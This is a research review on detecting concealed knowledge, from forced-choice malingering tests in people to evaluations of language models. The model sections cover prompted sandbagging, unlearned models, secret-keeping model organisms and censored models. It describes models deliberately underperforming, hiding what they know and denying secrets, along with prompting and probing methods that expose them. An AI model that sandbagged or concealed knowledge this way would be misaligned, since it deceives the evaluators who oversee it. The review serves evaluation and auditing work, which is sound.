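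A more recent version of the test does not use a fixed list. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) showed 81 people a dot moving across a map. Some of them knew where a fictional terrorist attack would take place. When the dot passed that spot, their breathing became shallower and their skin conductance rose. Neither happened in people who did not know the location.

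With a fixed list, the result depends on whether the examiner has thought of the right answer. If the missing woman is in a city not on the list, even a kidnapper may respond to every named city alike. In their 2012 review, Matsuda and colleagues therefore say that such a result shows only that the suspect does not recognise any of the items on the list.

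## Forced-choice tests and scores below chance

A *forced choice test* (FCT) uses only the answers a suspect chooses to give, unlike a concealed information test, which relies on responses the suspect cannot easily control. The examiner asks a series of questions, each with one right answer and one equally plausible wrong one, and tells the suspect to guess when unsure. A person who knows nothing should get about half of them right. A person who knows the answers and wants to seem ignorant will often pick more wrong answers than a guesser would. Someone who gets all 20 questions wrong has shown as much knowledge as someone who gets all 20 right, because a guesser would get each of those scores only about once in a million attempts.

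A forced choice test, like a concealed information test, cannot show where the knowledge came from, as Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) note in *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*.

### From feigned deafness to murder cases

Clinicians call the method *symptom validity testing*. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, traces it to examinations of people whose hearing loss seemed doubtful. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) describe one version in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. The examiner plays a sound on half of the trials and asks after each trial whether there was a sound. A deaf person can only guess, so someone who is right much less than half the time must be hearing the sounds.

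*The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues, 2019) describes an early criminal case in which a 64-year-old man charged with murdering his wife claimed to remember nothing of it. Examiners gave him a list of 20 words, then showed him pairs of words and asked which word in each pair had been on the list. He chose correctly three times, and only about one in 780 people who were guessing would do that badly. He had also recalled four of the words without help, one more than he then recognised.

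That test concerned his memory in general, but later examiners asked defendants about the crime itself. In three other homicide cases, defendants read statements about the events before the killing, half of them true and half invented, and said which were true. All three scored below chance.

Jelicic describes a 29-year-old man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he had no memory of it. Forensic scientists reconstructed the stabbing from blood spatter and wounds, and nobody told the man or his lawyer the results. Examiners wrote 25 two-option questions from the reconstruction, tried them on ten forensic psychologists, and dropped five because one option seemed more plausible than the other. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

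A guesser would get at least 14 wrong 5.8% of the time, so this result just misses the usual 5% threshold, which would require 15 wrong answers. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine, and Zago and colleagues repeat the claim. But 5.8% is the share of people with genuine amnesia who would score this badly by guessing. The chance that a person with this score has genuine amnesia also depends on how common feigning is. Suppose 40% of people who feign amnesia would score this low. If half of all amnesia claims are false, about 13% of the people with these scores really have amnesia. If only one claim in ten is false, more than half of them do. The court had other reasons to doubt this man, including his score of 32 on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms, where a score of 17 is enough to suggest feigning.

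Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a looser threshold of 20% instead of 5% when testing people who claim social security benefits. On a 20-question test, 13 wrong answers would then be enough to fail, and 13% of people who guessed every answer would fail.

### Easy tests with a cut-off

Many two-option tests for feigned memory loss do not depend on scores below chance. The best known is the *Test of Memory Malingering* (TOMM). Malingering means feigning an illness for some benefit. The examiner shows 50 drawings of common objects, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which the person saw before. The examiner repeats the whole procedure, then gives another recognition test 15 minutes later. A score below 45 on either of the last two tests suggests feigning.

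The TOMM works because it is much easier than it looks. People with real brain disorders do well on it, while people who feign impairment tend to assume that a patient would do badly. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* calls this a floor-effect strategy. Someone who gets 40 of 50 right fails the TOMM but scores far above the 25 expected from guessing. A score clearly below chance would be 18 or lower.

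Interpreting a below-chance score requires only a fair set of questions and the arithmetic of guessing. The cut-off of 45 depends on how well real patients do, and a patient with a severe enough impairment could fall below it without faking. Below-chance scores are therefore stronger evidence, but they are less common. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people with reported brain injury, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and found below-chance scores less often on the TOMM than on the other two. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) still describes such scores as the best indication of malingering that tests of effort can give.

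### How many liars the test catches

Ashkenazi and colleagues asked 277 students to deny that they studied at their own college. An interviewer on a video call asked each student 46 two-option questions, such as who the college president was. The researchers told students that those who fooled the interviewer would enter a prize draw and the rest would have to do a tedious writing task.

The questions came from a pool of 115. The researchers first tried them on 20 outsiders and dropped 24 questions for which fewer than 30% or more than 70% chose the right answer. They then tried the rest on 20 students and dropped 45 more that too few students could answer.

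A person who guesses on 46 two-choice questions can produce 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. About 1.9 trillion of these contain 16 or fewer right answers, so a guesser has a 2.7% chance of scoring 16 or lower. This chance is the sum of C(46, k) ÷ 2⁴⁶ for k from 0 to 16, where C(46, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. A cut-off of 17 would flag 5.2% of guessers, slightly more than the 5% that researchers usually allow, so Ashkenazi and colleagues used 16.

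Of the 277 students, 86 failed by scoring 16 or lower, a sensitivity of 31%. The AUROC was 0.63. A failing score is about 11 times as common among these liars as it would be among guessers, so it is strong evidence of knowledge, but a passing score is weak evidence of ignorance because 69% of the liars also passed. In seven earlier experiments with staged crimes, sensitivity ranged from 27% to 59%.

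Every participant was lying, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the test misclassifies truthful people. Ashkenazi and colleagues took their reported specificity of 95% from the guessing model, and the AUROC depends on the same assumption. Real outsiders might not choose each option equally often. If the wrong options were slightly more appealing and outsiders chose the right one 45% of the time, about 11% of them would score 16 or lower. At 40%, the figure would be 28%. The trial with 20 outsiders makes a large imbalance unlikely, but it can't replace giving the finished test to people who don't know the answers.

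In a study by Zago and colleagues, 40 volunteers stabbed a mannequin with a fake knife, and 20 of them then feigned amnesia. The feigners scored below chance as a group on 25 questions. The other 20 remembered the scene and answered truthfully. The study included no one who was ignorant of the scene, so it shows only that feigners differ from people who remember, which is unsurprising.

### People who randomise their answers

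Most of the liars go undetected because they work out how the test works. Orthey and colleagues sort examinees by strategy. Fewer than 5% answer correctly. About 40% avoid the right answers, and the test catches these people. Another 45 to 50% realise that too many wrong answers would look suspicious, so they mix right and wrong ones. Someone who knows every answer but deliberately gets 23 of 46 right has the same score as an average guesser.

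The scores fit this account. The students averaged 19.9 right answers, only about three below the 23 expected from guessing, but the variance of their scores was 56.9, compared with 11.5 for guessing. Some strongly avoided the right answers, while others chose them more often than a guesser would.

People are poor at imitating chance, however, and the order of their answers may reveal the attempt. People trying to produce a random sequence of two options switch about 60% of the time, while a coin would switch 50%. The *runs test* counts unbroken stretches of right or wrong answers, so the sequence right, right, wrong, right has three runs. A guesser averages 23.5 runs over 46 questions. The 53 students who scored between 22 and 24 averaged 25.8.

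Ashkenazi and colleagues also flagged students whose scores had passed but who had fewer than 18 or more than 28 runs. That caught another 28 students and raised sensitivity from 31% to 41%. But about 10% of guessers also fall outside that range, so the gain is smaller than it looks. Applying both rules would fail around 13% of guessers instead of 2.7%. Two of the seven earlier experiments also tried a runs test, and it caught nobody the score had missed.

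A longer test should help, because the difference between switching answers 50% and 60% of the time is hard to detect in a few questions. Over 20 questions, a person who switches 60% of the time makes about two more switches than a typical guesser, which is less than one standard deviation. Over 100 questions, the difference is about ten switches, or two standard deviations. Orthey and colleagues therefore used 100 trials with people who were pretending to be colour-blind, and analysed only those who said they had tried to randomise. Among the 37 who took the standard version, the total score had an AUROC of 0.53, close to useless, and the runs test reached 0.69. The researchers again used computer-generated guesses for comparison, but these are a reasonable stand-in for the answers of someone to whom the red and green squares look identical.

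In a second version, 36 people saw squares of varying faintness. Faintness should not affect the answers of someone who cannot tell the colours apart, but some of the pretenders changed their answers with it. Testing for this pattern gave an AUROC of 0.70 and identified 28% of the pretenders at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### Language models told to underperform

Evaluators could apply the same reasoning to a language model that does badly on a multiple-choice exam, provided the exam is long enough. With two options per question, the exam needs at least five questions, because a guesser gets all five wrong 3.1% of the time. With four options the minimum is 11 questions, and with ten options it is 29. On any shorter exam, a guesser would score zero more than 5% of the time. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) makes a similar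 point about hearing tests, where a lower limit for chance exists only if there are few options and enough trials.

An AI model can easily take a long test. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, on ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered 500 questions per subject under each of four kinds of instruction, giving 24,000 answers in all. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. Cacioli decided in advance to count the method as successful if, under this instruction, at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing.

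None of the models scored below chance when instructed to do badly. The lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before on 61 to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, but by favouring the middle of the list, choosing option E on 31.8% of questions and F on 26.1%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points under the instruction.

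When another instruction asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4–5.4% in three subjects but stayed at 12% in law, and Phi's fell to 3.0–8.4%. These two models could therefore find the right answer and avoid it, at least in some subjects, but did not do so when told only to underperform. Llama's accuracy stayed above 10% even with the more specific instruction.

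Cacioli's second study that month, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested whether E and F had held tempting wrong answers in this set of questions. It rotated the options on 2,000 questions so that every option moved to a new letter. Llama was again the only model that obeyed, and its accuracy with the options in their original order fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E on 51.2% of questions before the rotation and on 49.9% after it. With the rotated options, it got 72.1% right when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

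The result is less clear for individual questions. Cacioli had predicted that Llama would keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation. It kept the letter on 37.3%, followed the content to its new position on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. Llama strongly preferred E across the whole exam, but some of its knowledge still affected its answers. If it had ignored content completely, it would have chosen E about half the time whether or not E was right, but it chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right.

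In a third study, the answers showed almost no trace of knowledge. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), Llama-3-8B had to identify the answer most likely to be correct and then choose a different one. Following this instruction should have lowered its accuracy well below the 10% expected by chance. Instead it chose option I on 99.9% of questions and scored 9.9%. The newer Llama-3.1-8B chose I on 87.4% and scored 12.8%.

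These are small models from 2024, and all were following an explicit instruction. Today's leading models may be able to avoid the right answer on each question, in which case the below-chance test would work on them. They may also be able to answer correctly just often enough to look ignorant, as many people do. Cacioli's results show only that a model can know the answers, deliberately do badly, and never score below chance.

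### How a positional habit imitates ignorance

Consider an exam of 100 four-option questions on which each letter is right 25 times. Three models take it, and two of them know every answer. The table gives the number of questions each gets right, according to where the right answer is:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and guesses (average) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 25 |
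| Knows everything and always picks B | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Knows everything and avoids the right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing for below-chance scores catches a model that is hiding knowledge only if it avoids the right answers. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses would score 16 or lower about 2% of the time and would almost never score zero. A model that knows the answers but always picks B scores about the same as one that guesses, because the position of the right answer is unrelated to the subject of the question. An evaluator who sees only the totals would conclude that both models lack the knowledge.

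Counting how often a model picks each letter shows whether it favors one, but not whether it knows anything, since a model that knows nothing could also pick B every time. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), an experimental model called Cloe, which had not been told to hide anything, answered A on 98.6% of 14,042 four-option questions. Its score of 22.97% at first looked like a catastrophic loss of ability.

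The same case shows that a positional habit can also look like concealment. Cloe scored 22.97% on 14,042 questions because it kept choosing A, which was the right letter on slightly less than a quarter of them. A guesser with a 25% chance on each question would score that low less than once in ten million attempts, so the simple binomial rule would wrongly classify Cloe as avoiding right answers. The rule assumes that each answer is an independent guess, which isn't true of a model that repeats one letter. Evaluators can make the assumption hold by shuffling the options at random for every question.

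Researchers can also avoid using answer letters by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option. This can change the result of an unlearning study. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when researchers scored the letters, but not as fully when they scored the text. Part of what looks like lost or recovered knowledge may therefore be a change in how the model handles the multiple-choice format.

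Another option is to check which questions a model gets wrong. A weak test-taker should mostly miss hard questions, so one that misses easy ones and gets hard ones right is suspicious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied a statistic based on this idea, with the cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine results. The statistic caught models that underperformed on selected questions but missed most of those that underperformed evenly across the exam, because their pattern of answers resembled a weaker model's.

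### Measuring avoidance by degrees

A forced-choice test scores each answer only as right or wrong, which discards most of the information in a model's output. Suppose an examiner asks in which of 12 cities an invented person was born. A model that never learned the fact might give each city a probability of about 8%, a log-probability of −2.5 nats. A model that learned the fact and then had it suppressed might give the true city only 0.01%, or −9.2 nats, which sets it apart from the other cities.

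Counting wrong answers would rarely separate these two models. If an examiner asks about 48 people, a guesser gets four right on average, one or none right 8% of the time, and none right 1.5% of the time, so only a score of zero would count as below chance. But the models' log probabilities for the right answer differ by almost seven nats on every question. Comparing them is a graded version of the forced-choice idea. If a model gives the right answer a much lower probability than a model that never learned it would, that is a sign of suppressed knowledge.

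The idea has a precedent in work on unlearning. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) describes a "Streisand effect", in which trying to make a model forget some examples leaves its confidence on them so unusual that they stand out. Kaleem's unlearned models showed this effect by giving the true birth cities far too little probability.

Unlike the binomial test, this test has no baseline that an evaluator can calculate by hand. A model that never learned where someone was born may still assign Paris a higher probability than Oslo, so the evaluator needs a reference model that was never taught the fact to measure the baseline. Unlearning can also damage a model more generally and lower the probability of many correct answers, so the evaluator should also check facts that neither model learned.

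The wording of the question also affects the result. Yang and Yeung looked at unlearned models that seemed close to a never-taught reference on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the same facts, the average loss was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, so the right answers were more probable than they should have been. Kaleem mistakenly cites this gap as an example of answers pushed too low. A model can avoid an answer in the wording it was trained to avoid and still favour it in another, so an evaluator has to try several wordings and check whether the right answers are too probable as well as too improbable.

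## Getting the answer out by prompting

A score below chance reveals knowledge only if a model avoids the right answer. Evaluators more often try to get the model to give that answer by changing the prompt, not the weights. They only need to send text and read replies, which is usually all the access outside auditors get before a company releases a model.

A prompt can fail because the model refuses to answer, either openly or by claiming not to know. It can also fail because its wording doesn't bring out an answer the model has, or because the model lacks the knowledge. An evaluator has to rule out refusals and poor wording before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

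A poorly prompted model can fail to show what it knows even when it isn't hiding anything. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimated that leading models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts it tested. When the models had to answer directly, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of those facts. Letting them reason first cut the failures to 11 or 12%. An evaluator who asked each question once and allowed no reasoning would therefore mistake a good deal of stored knowledge for ignorance.

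### Changing the question

Each way of varying a prompt removes one explanation for failure, but most can also help a model that doesn't know the answer:

| Technique | Explanation it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or translating the question | The model is blocked only on the wording used in training | The new wording may contain hints |
| Adding worked examples | The model misunderstood the task or the answer format | The examples may contain related facts |
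| Asking indirectly or giving a clue | The model withholds the fact only when asked directly | An ignorant model may work out the answer from the clue |
| Asking the model to try again | The first answer was a slip | Feedback makes guessing easier |
| Starting the answer for the model | The model would have refused | The opening words may give the answer away |
| Sampling many answers | The right answer is available but improbable | Lucky guesses accumulate |

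*Cascade* (2026) combines several of these techniques. It uses TOFU, an unlearning benchmark of questions about invented authors. It tests each of 400 facts with the original question, a paraphrase, indirect questions, partial clues and explicit requests for the fact, which gives 4,400 replies per model. Every type of prompt covers the same facts, so differences in success between prompt types cannot be due to some facts being harder than others. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) adds questions in other languages, conversations that introduce a clue gradually, and prompts that mention a forgotten subject alongside one the model should still know.

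Telling a model which answers are wrong can raise the score it gets by guessing, so second attempts need a new baseline. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) asked unlearned models WMDP questions and then had them revise their answers, either with explicit correction or with only a request to reconsider. If an evaluator points out every wrong answer to a four-option question and allows one more try, a guesser gets 25% right at first and a third of the remaining 75% on the second try, or 50% in all. Asking a model to reconsider without saying whether it was right avoids this problem.

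Giving a model the start of the answer can help if it has trouble with recall, but this method needs a control too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the correct answer and has the model produce the rest. It compares the result with those for wrong first tokens that begin the same type of answer and were about as probable as the correct one beforehand. This helps separate recall from a general tendency to finish any plausible name.

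### Why multiple-choice and free-text results differ

Models usually score higher on multiple-choice questions than when they have to produce the answer themselves. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that multiple choice mainly tests whether a model can rank or check the given answers, and that shortcuts can raise the score. A model that passes a multiple-choice test but fails in free text may therefore have partial knowledge and not be hiding anything.

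Multiple-choice tests can hide knowledge in unlearned models. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may choose the wrong letter and then reveal the right content in its explanation. The paper also reports that a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions under every sampling setting, about what guessing among four options would give. When a fifth option was added, an apology for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Without any options, it produced gibberish. The 26% score shows that the model no longer handled these questions normally, but not whether its weights still held the biology.

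Asking the same questions with and without answer options would help, but some questions make no sense without them. O'Brien and colleagues had another model sort WMDP's biology questions into those that work only as multiple choice and those that can also stand alone. Evaluators comparing the two formats should use only questions that can stand alone, so that both formats test the same facts.

### Sampling many answers

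Most unlearning benchmarks use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always produces its most probable next token and so gives the same reply to a prompt every time. Chat services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an improbable answer sometimes appears. Once the model produces the first token of a suppressed answer, it may be very likely to produce the rest.

Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 replies to each question and estimated how often at least one of a given number of replies would contain the right answer. These are their results for TOFU, with the sampling as random as their settings allowed:

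| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which learned the facts | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never-taught reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. This conclusion is too strong for the TOFU results, because their reference model, which was never taught the material, also gave the right answer to 62.2% of the questions at least once in 128 replies. Some of the questions are easy to guess. For example, one asks which field an invented author writes about, and a model that names many fields will eventually name the right one. The NPO model's 74.5% is only 12 points above the reference, and BLUR-NPO stayed below the reference throughout.

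RULE's score of 4.1% is far below what a model that had never learned the facts would get. Reisizadeh and colleagues present it as almost no leakage, but it suggests that RULE taught the model to avoid the right answers, just as a below-chance score on a forced-choice test suggests that a person is avoiding them.

Repeated sampling is even less informative for multiple-choice questions. Random guessing on a four-option question will produce the right letter at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Any count of questions answered correctly at least once therefore needs to be compared with the count for a reference model sampled the same number of times.

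Sampling settings also matter. The *top-p* setting, for example, limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set it to 0.2, sampling more replies barely increased leakage, probably because many replies were nearly identical. Even varied sampling can miss stored knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found stored answers that never appeared in 1,000 tries.

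### Altered prompts on unlearned models

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed or replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them. They also tried prompts with five worked examples.

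They scored the models in two main ways. *Output accuracy* grades the letter the model writes, while *logit-based accuracy* grades whichever of the four letters the model scores highest. If a model had the knowledge but refused or wrote something else, logit-based accuracy should be higher than output accuracy. For some models, they also trained classifiers to read the answer from the activations.

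Measured accuracy after RMU depends heavily on how invalid replies are scored. After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered only 37% of the original questions with a valid letter, and 39% of those answers were right. Its accuracy is therefore 39% if invalid replies are excluded, 14% if they count as wrong, and 30% if they count as random guesses. Its logit-based accuracy is also 30%.

The 39% score is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because clues in WMDP's answer options can produce a score that high on their own. When the model gave an invalid reply, its highest-scoring letter was right only 25% of the time, as expected from guessing, so the bad formatting was not masking correct answers.

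None of the rewritten prompts recovered much from RMU, but *Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM) failed the test. ELM had cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but putting a passage of meaningless Hindi text before each question raised it to 57.3%. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so luck cannot explain the rise, even though the researchers tried about 20 kinds of prompt. The Hindi filler had a similar effect on four other models treated with ELM. It contained no biology, so the models must still have had much of the knowledge. English and Latin filler raised Zephyr's accuracy only to 39%, and Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi worked better.

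Models treated with the other seven methods resisted the prompts. RMU and two others left general ability largely intact. The remaining four also lowered scores on a general test, so their models may have resisted partly because they had become worse at answering questions. That test has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points, which is too large to detect small losses.

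RMU did much worse in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which used TOFU and a forget set of about 40 questions. Prompts written to recover the facts succeeded on average 72.8 to 84.3% of the time against RMU, NPO and two related methods, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different facts and prompts. TOFU answers can also be guessed, so a model that was never taught the facts would be a better baseline than the model without unlearning.

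Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust removal, but resisting prompts is a weaker standard than resisting fine-tuning, which RMU had already failed.

### Models trained to keep a secret

With unlearned models, researchers do not know how much knowledge is left to find. A *model organism* avoids this problem, because researchers deliberately train it to show a behaviour such as concealment and so know what it is hiding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

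- One family gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
- Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in the form of a telegram, without revealing what the instruction was.
- The last gave advice suited to a user of one gender, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets about as well as models that had the information in the prompt. A smaller model then played the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for, read one exchange with the secret-keeper and guessed. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. For the instruction, another model rated how close the best guess came, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows the results when the exchange began with a direct demand for the secret:

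| What the auditor received | Secret word (% correct) | Encoded instruction (score) | User's gender (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand and the reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Plus a reply after many examples of secrets being revealed | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Plus a reply sampled with more randomness | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| Plus the model's continuation of an answer already begun | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Plus the model's continuation of the user's next message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

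Having the model continue a text worked extremely well on two of the families. The researchers had trained the models to deny the secret when replying as the assistant. If the reply already begins with an admission, the most probable continuation is the secret. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation may avoid the training altogether. Methods that read the model's activations also helped on these two families, but less.

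Almost no prompting method revealed the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that one English token, and asking for the word in another language worked notably better. But the word was not well hidden in ordinary conversation. When users asked for hints, the auditor guessed the word from the hints alone 42% of the time.

These success rates measure how well an auditor identifies a secret that it knows exists. They don't show how often the same techniques would suggest a secret in a model that has none. Such false positives matter because a model told to continue "My secret is" will write something even if it has no secret. The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game came closer to testing for them by mixing sandbagging models with ordinary ones.

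### Models censored by their developers

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, so the researchers did not have to create the concealment themselves. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false statements about them, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

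The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their techniques and 90 to test them. They scored an outright refusal higher than a false answer, so the selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over ones it refused to answer. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied over 1,500 facts that good answers might mention, and another model checked these facts.

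They scored each reply on its own and also pooled ten replies to each question. In the pooled score, a fact counted only if more replies stated it than contradicted it. This gives less credit to lucky guesses than counting a fact that appears once. The table shows the percentage of facts that each model revealed over ten replies:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Worked examples | Text continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
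| Qwen3-32B | 69 | 86 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 | 50 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26 | 92 | 87 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41 | 87 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40 | 67 | 81 |

GPT-4.1-mini revealed 98% of the facts under the same scoring. The worked examples were 16 questions on unrelated subjects, with the censored model's own correct answers. For text continuation, the researchers dropped the chat format and presented the question as part of a document for the model to continue. Neither technique supplied the facts being scored, so those facts must have come from the models.

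Worked examples of honest answers made Qwen3-32B's answers more honest, but unrelated chat in the prompt also made them markedly more honest. Much of the examples' effect therefore came from filling the prompt with earlier conversation, rather than from their honesty. The benefit peaked at 16 examples.

The technique that worked best on models trained to keep secrets failed here. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B continue the user's message, the share of facts it revealed fell from 69% to 54%. The model usually finished the message and then wrote another censored reply. Qwen3-VL-8B tended to stop after a few words.

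Refusal and concealment were also separate problems. When the researchers wrote the start of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.0% of replies, but the share of replies containing a falsehood did not fall (45.4% before, 48.3% after). Counting only refusals would therefore have missed most of this model's censorship.

The researchers showed each model its own earlier replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether the replies were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful replies and 8% of its truthful ones. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 96% and 29%, respectively. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes for only 21% of the untruthful replies but 52% of the truthful ones. The researchers left out replies that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful, so accuracy on all replies would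 probably be lower.

### How realistic trained concealers are

Training can make a model organism's activations unrealistically easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with their original versions and found traces of the training subject in the activations. Ordinary training on varied material would probably leave much weaker traces. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an early version of the secret-word models and then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related training data.

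The training method also affects how easily auditors can find a model organism's hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator audit 56 models with hidden behaviours. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations, and further training models not to confess made them harder to audit. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) warns that a technique's success on model organisms may reflect how researchers trained them more than how good the technique is.

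Researchers can also deliberately train a model organism to resist each of these techniques in turn, which can make its knowledge harder to extract than that of a model that wasn't built for studying concealment. The developers of the censored models probably did not train them to resist these particular techniques.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, did this with models that look for security flaws in code. They argue that a useful model organism should withhold only what its overseer could not find alone, keep withholding it under pressure, and still have the knowledge. A technique's success on an organism that gives in after a few prompts is little evidence that it will work on harder cases, and its failure is no evidence against it if the organism has lost the ability.

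In one study, researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to report flaws that a weaker model could also find and withhold the difficult kinds, which the weaker model usually missed. Before this training, the model described 71% of the difficult flaws correctly. The researchers compared the trained model with a *password-locked model*, which performs badly unless a set phrase is in the prompt. Without the password, the locked model reported 0.7% of the difficult flaws. Showing it one worked example raised this to 13.7%, and ten rounds of questioning by the weaker model raised it to 39.2%.

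The new organism reported none of the flaws in the 51 difficult cases under any of these prompts, though it still found 93 to 98% of the easy flaws. It frequently named the difficult flaws in the reasoning it wrote before answering, which the questioner could not see, and did so about as often as the original model. Finke and colleagues had trained the organism to resist this kind of questioning, so its behaviour does not predict how a natural concealer would respond.

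## Linear probes and recognition of the right answer

When prompting fails, as it did on the model Finke and colleagues trained, someone with a copy of the model can examine the activations that produce its answers. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict one piece of information.

### Building a probe

GPT-2 Small computes 768 activations per token at each layer. To test whether these activations encode the birth cities of invented people, a researcher runs sentences such as "Anna Kovel was born in the city of" through the model, saves the 768 numbers at the last token, and labels each set with the person's birth city. For each city, a computer then finds a set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the activations high for people born there. The model's own weights don't change.

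The researcher then tests the probe on people who were not in its training data. With 12 cities, guessing would be right one time in 12. If the probe does clearly better, the activations for these new people must have something in common with those for other people born in the same city. The probe can't have supplied the new people's birthplaces, because its training data didn't include them.

Other probes judge whether a proposed answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and records the activations at the last token of each. It fits a separate probe for every layer, picks the best layer on a second set of questions, and reports that layer's result on a third. The third set is necessary because the best of 30 layers will score well on the second set by luck, even if no layer carries the information.

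### Probes that learn the answers themselves

A linear probe with 768 numbers per text can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred texts perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training texts is no evidence about the model. Testing it on new texts doesn't help if they repeat facts from the training texts. A probe trained on "Anna Kovel was born in" and tested on "Anna Kovel grew up in" may have learned only that the name Anna Kovel goes with Paris.

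In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained probes to predict those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so any success beyond guessing had to come from the probe memorising each word's tag.

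| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (*selectivity*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

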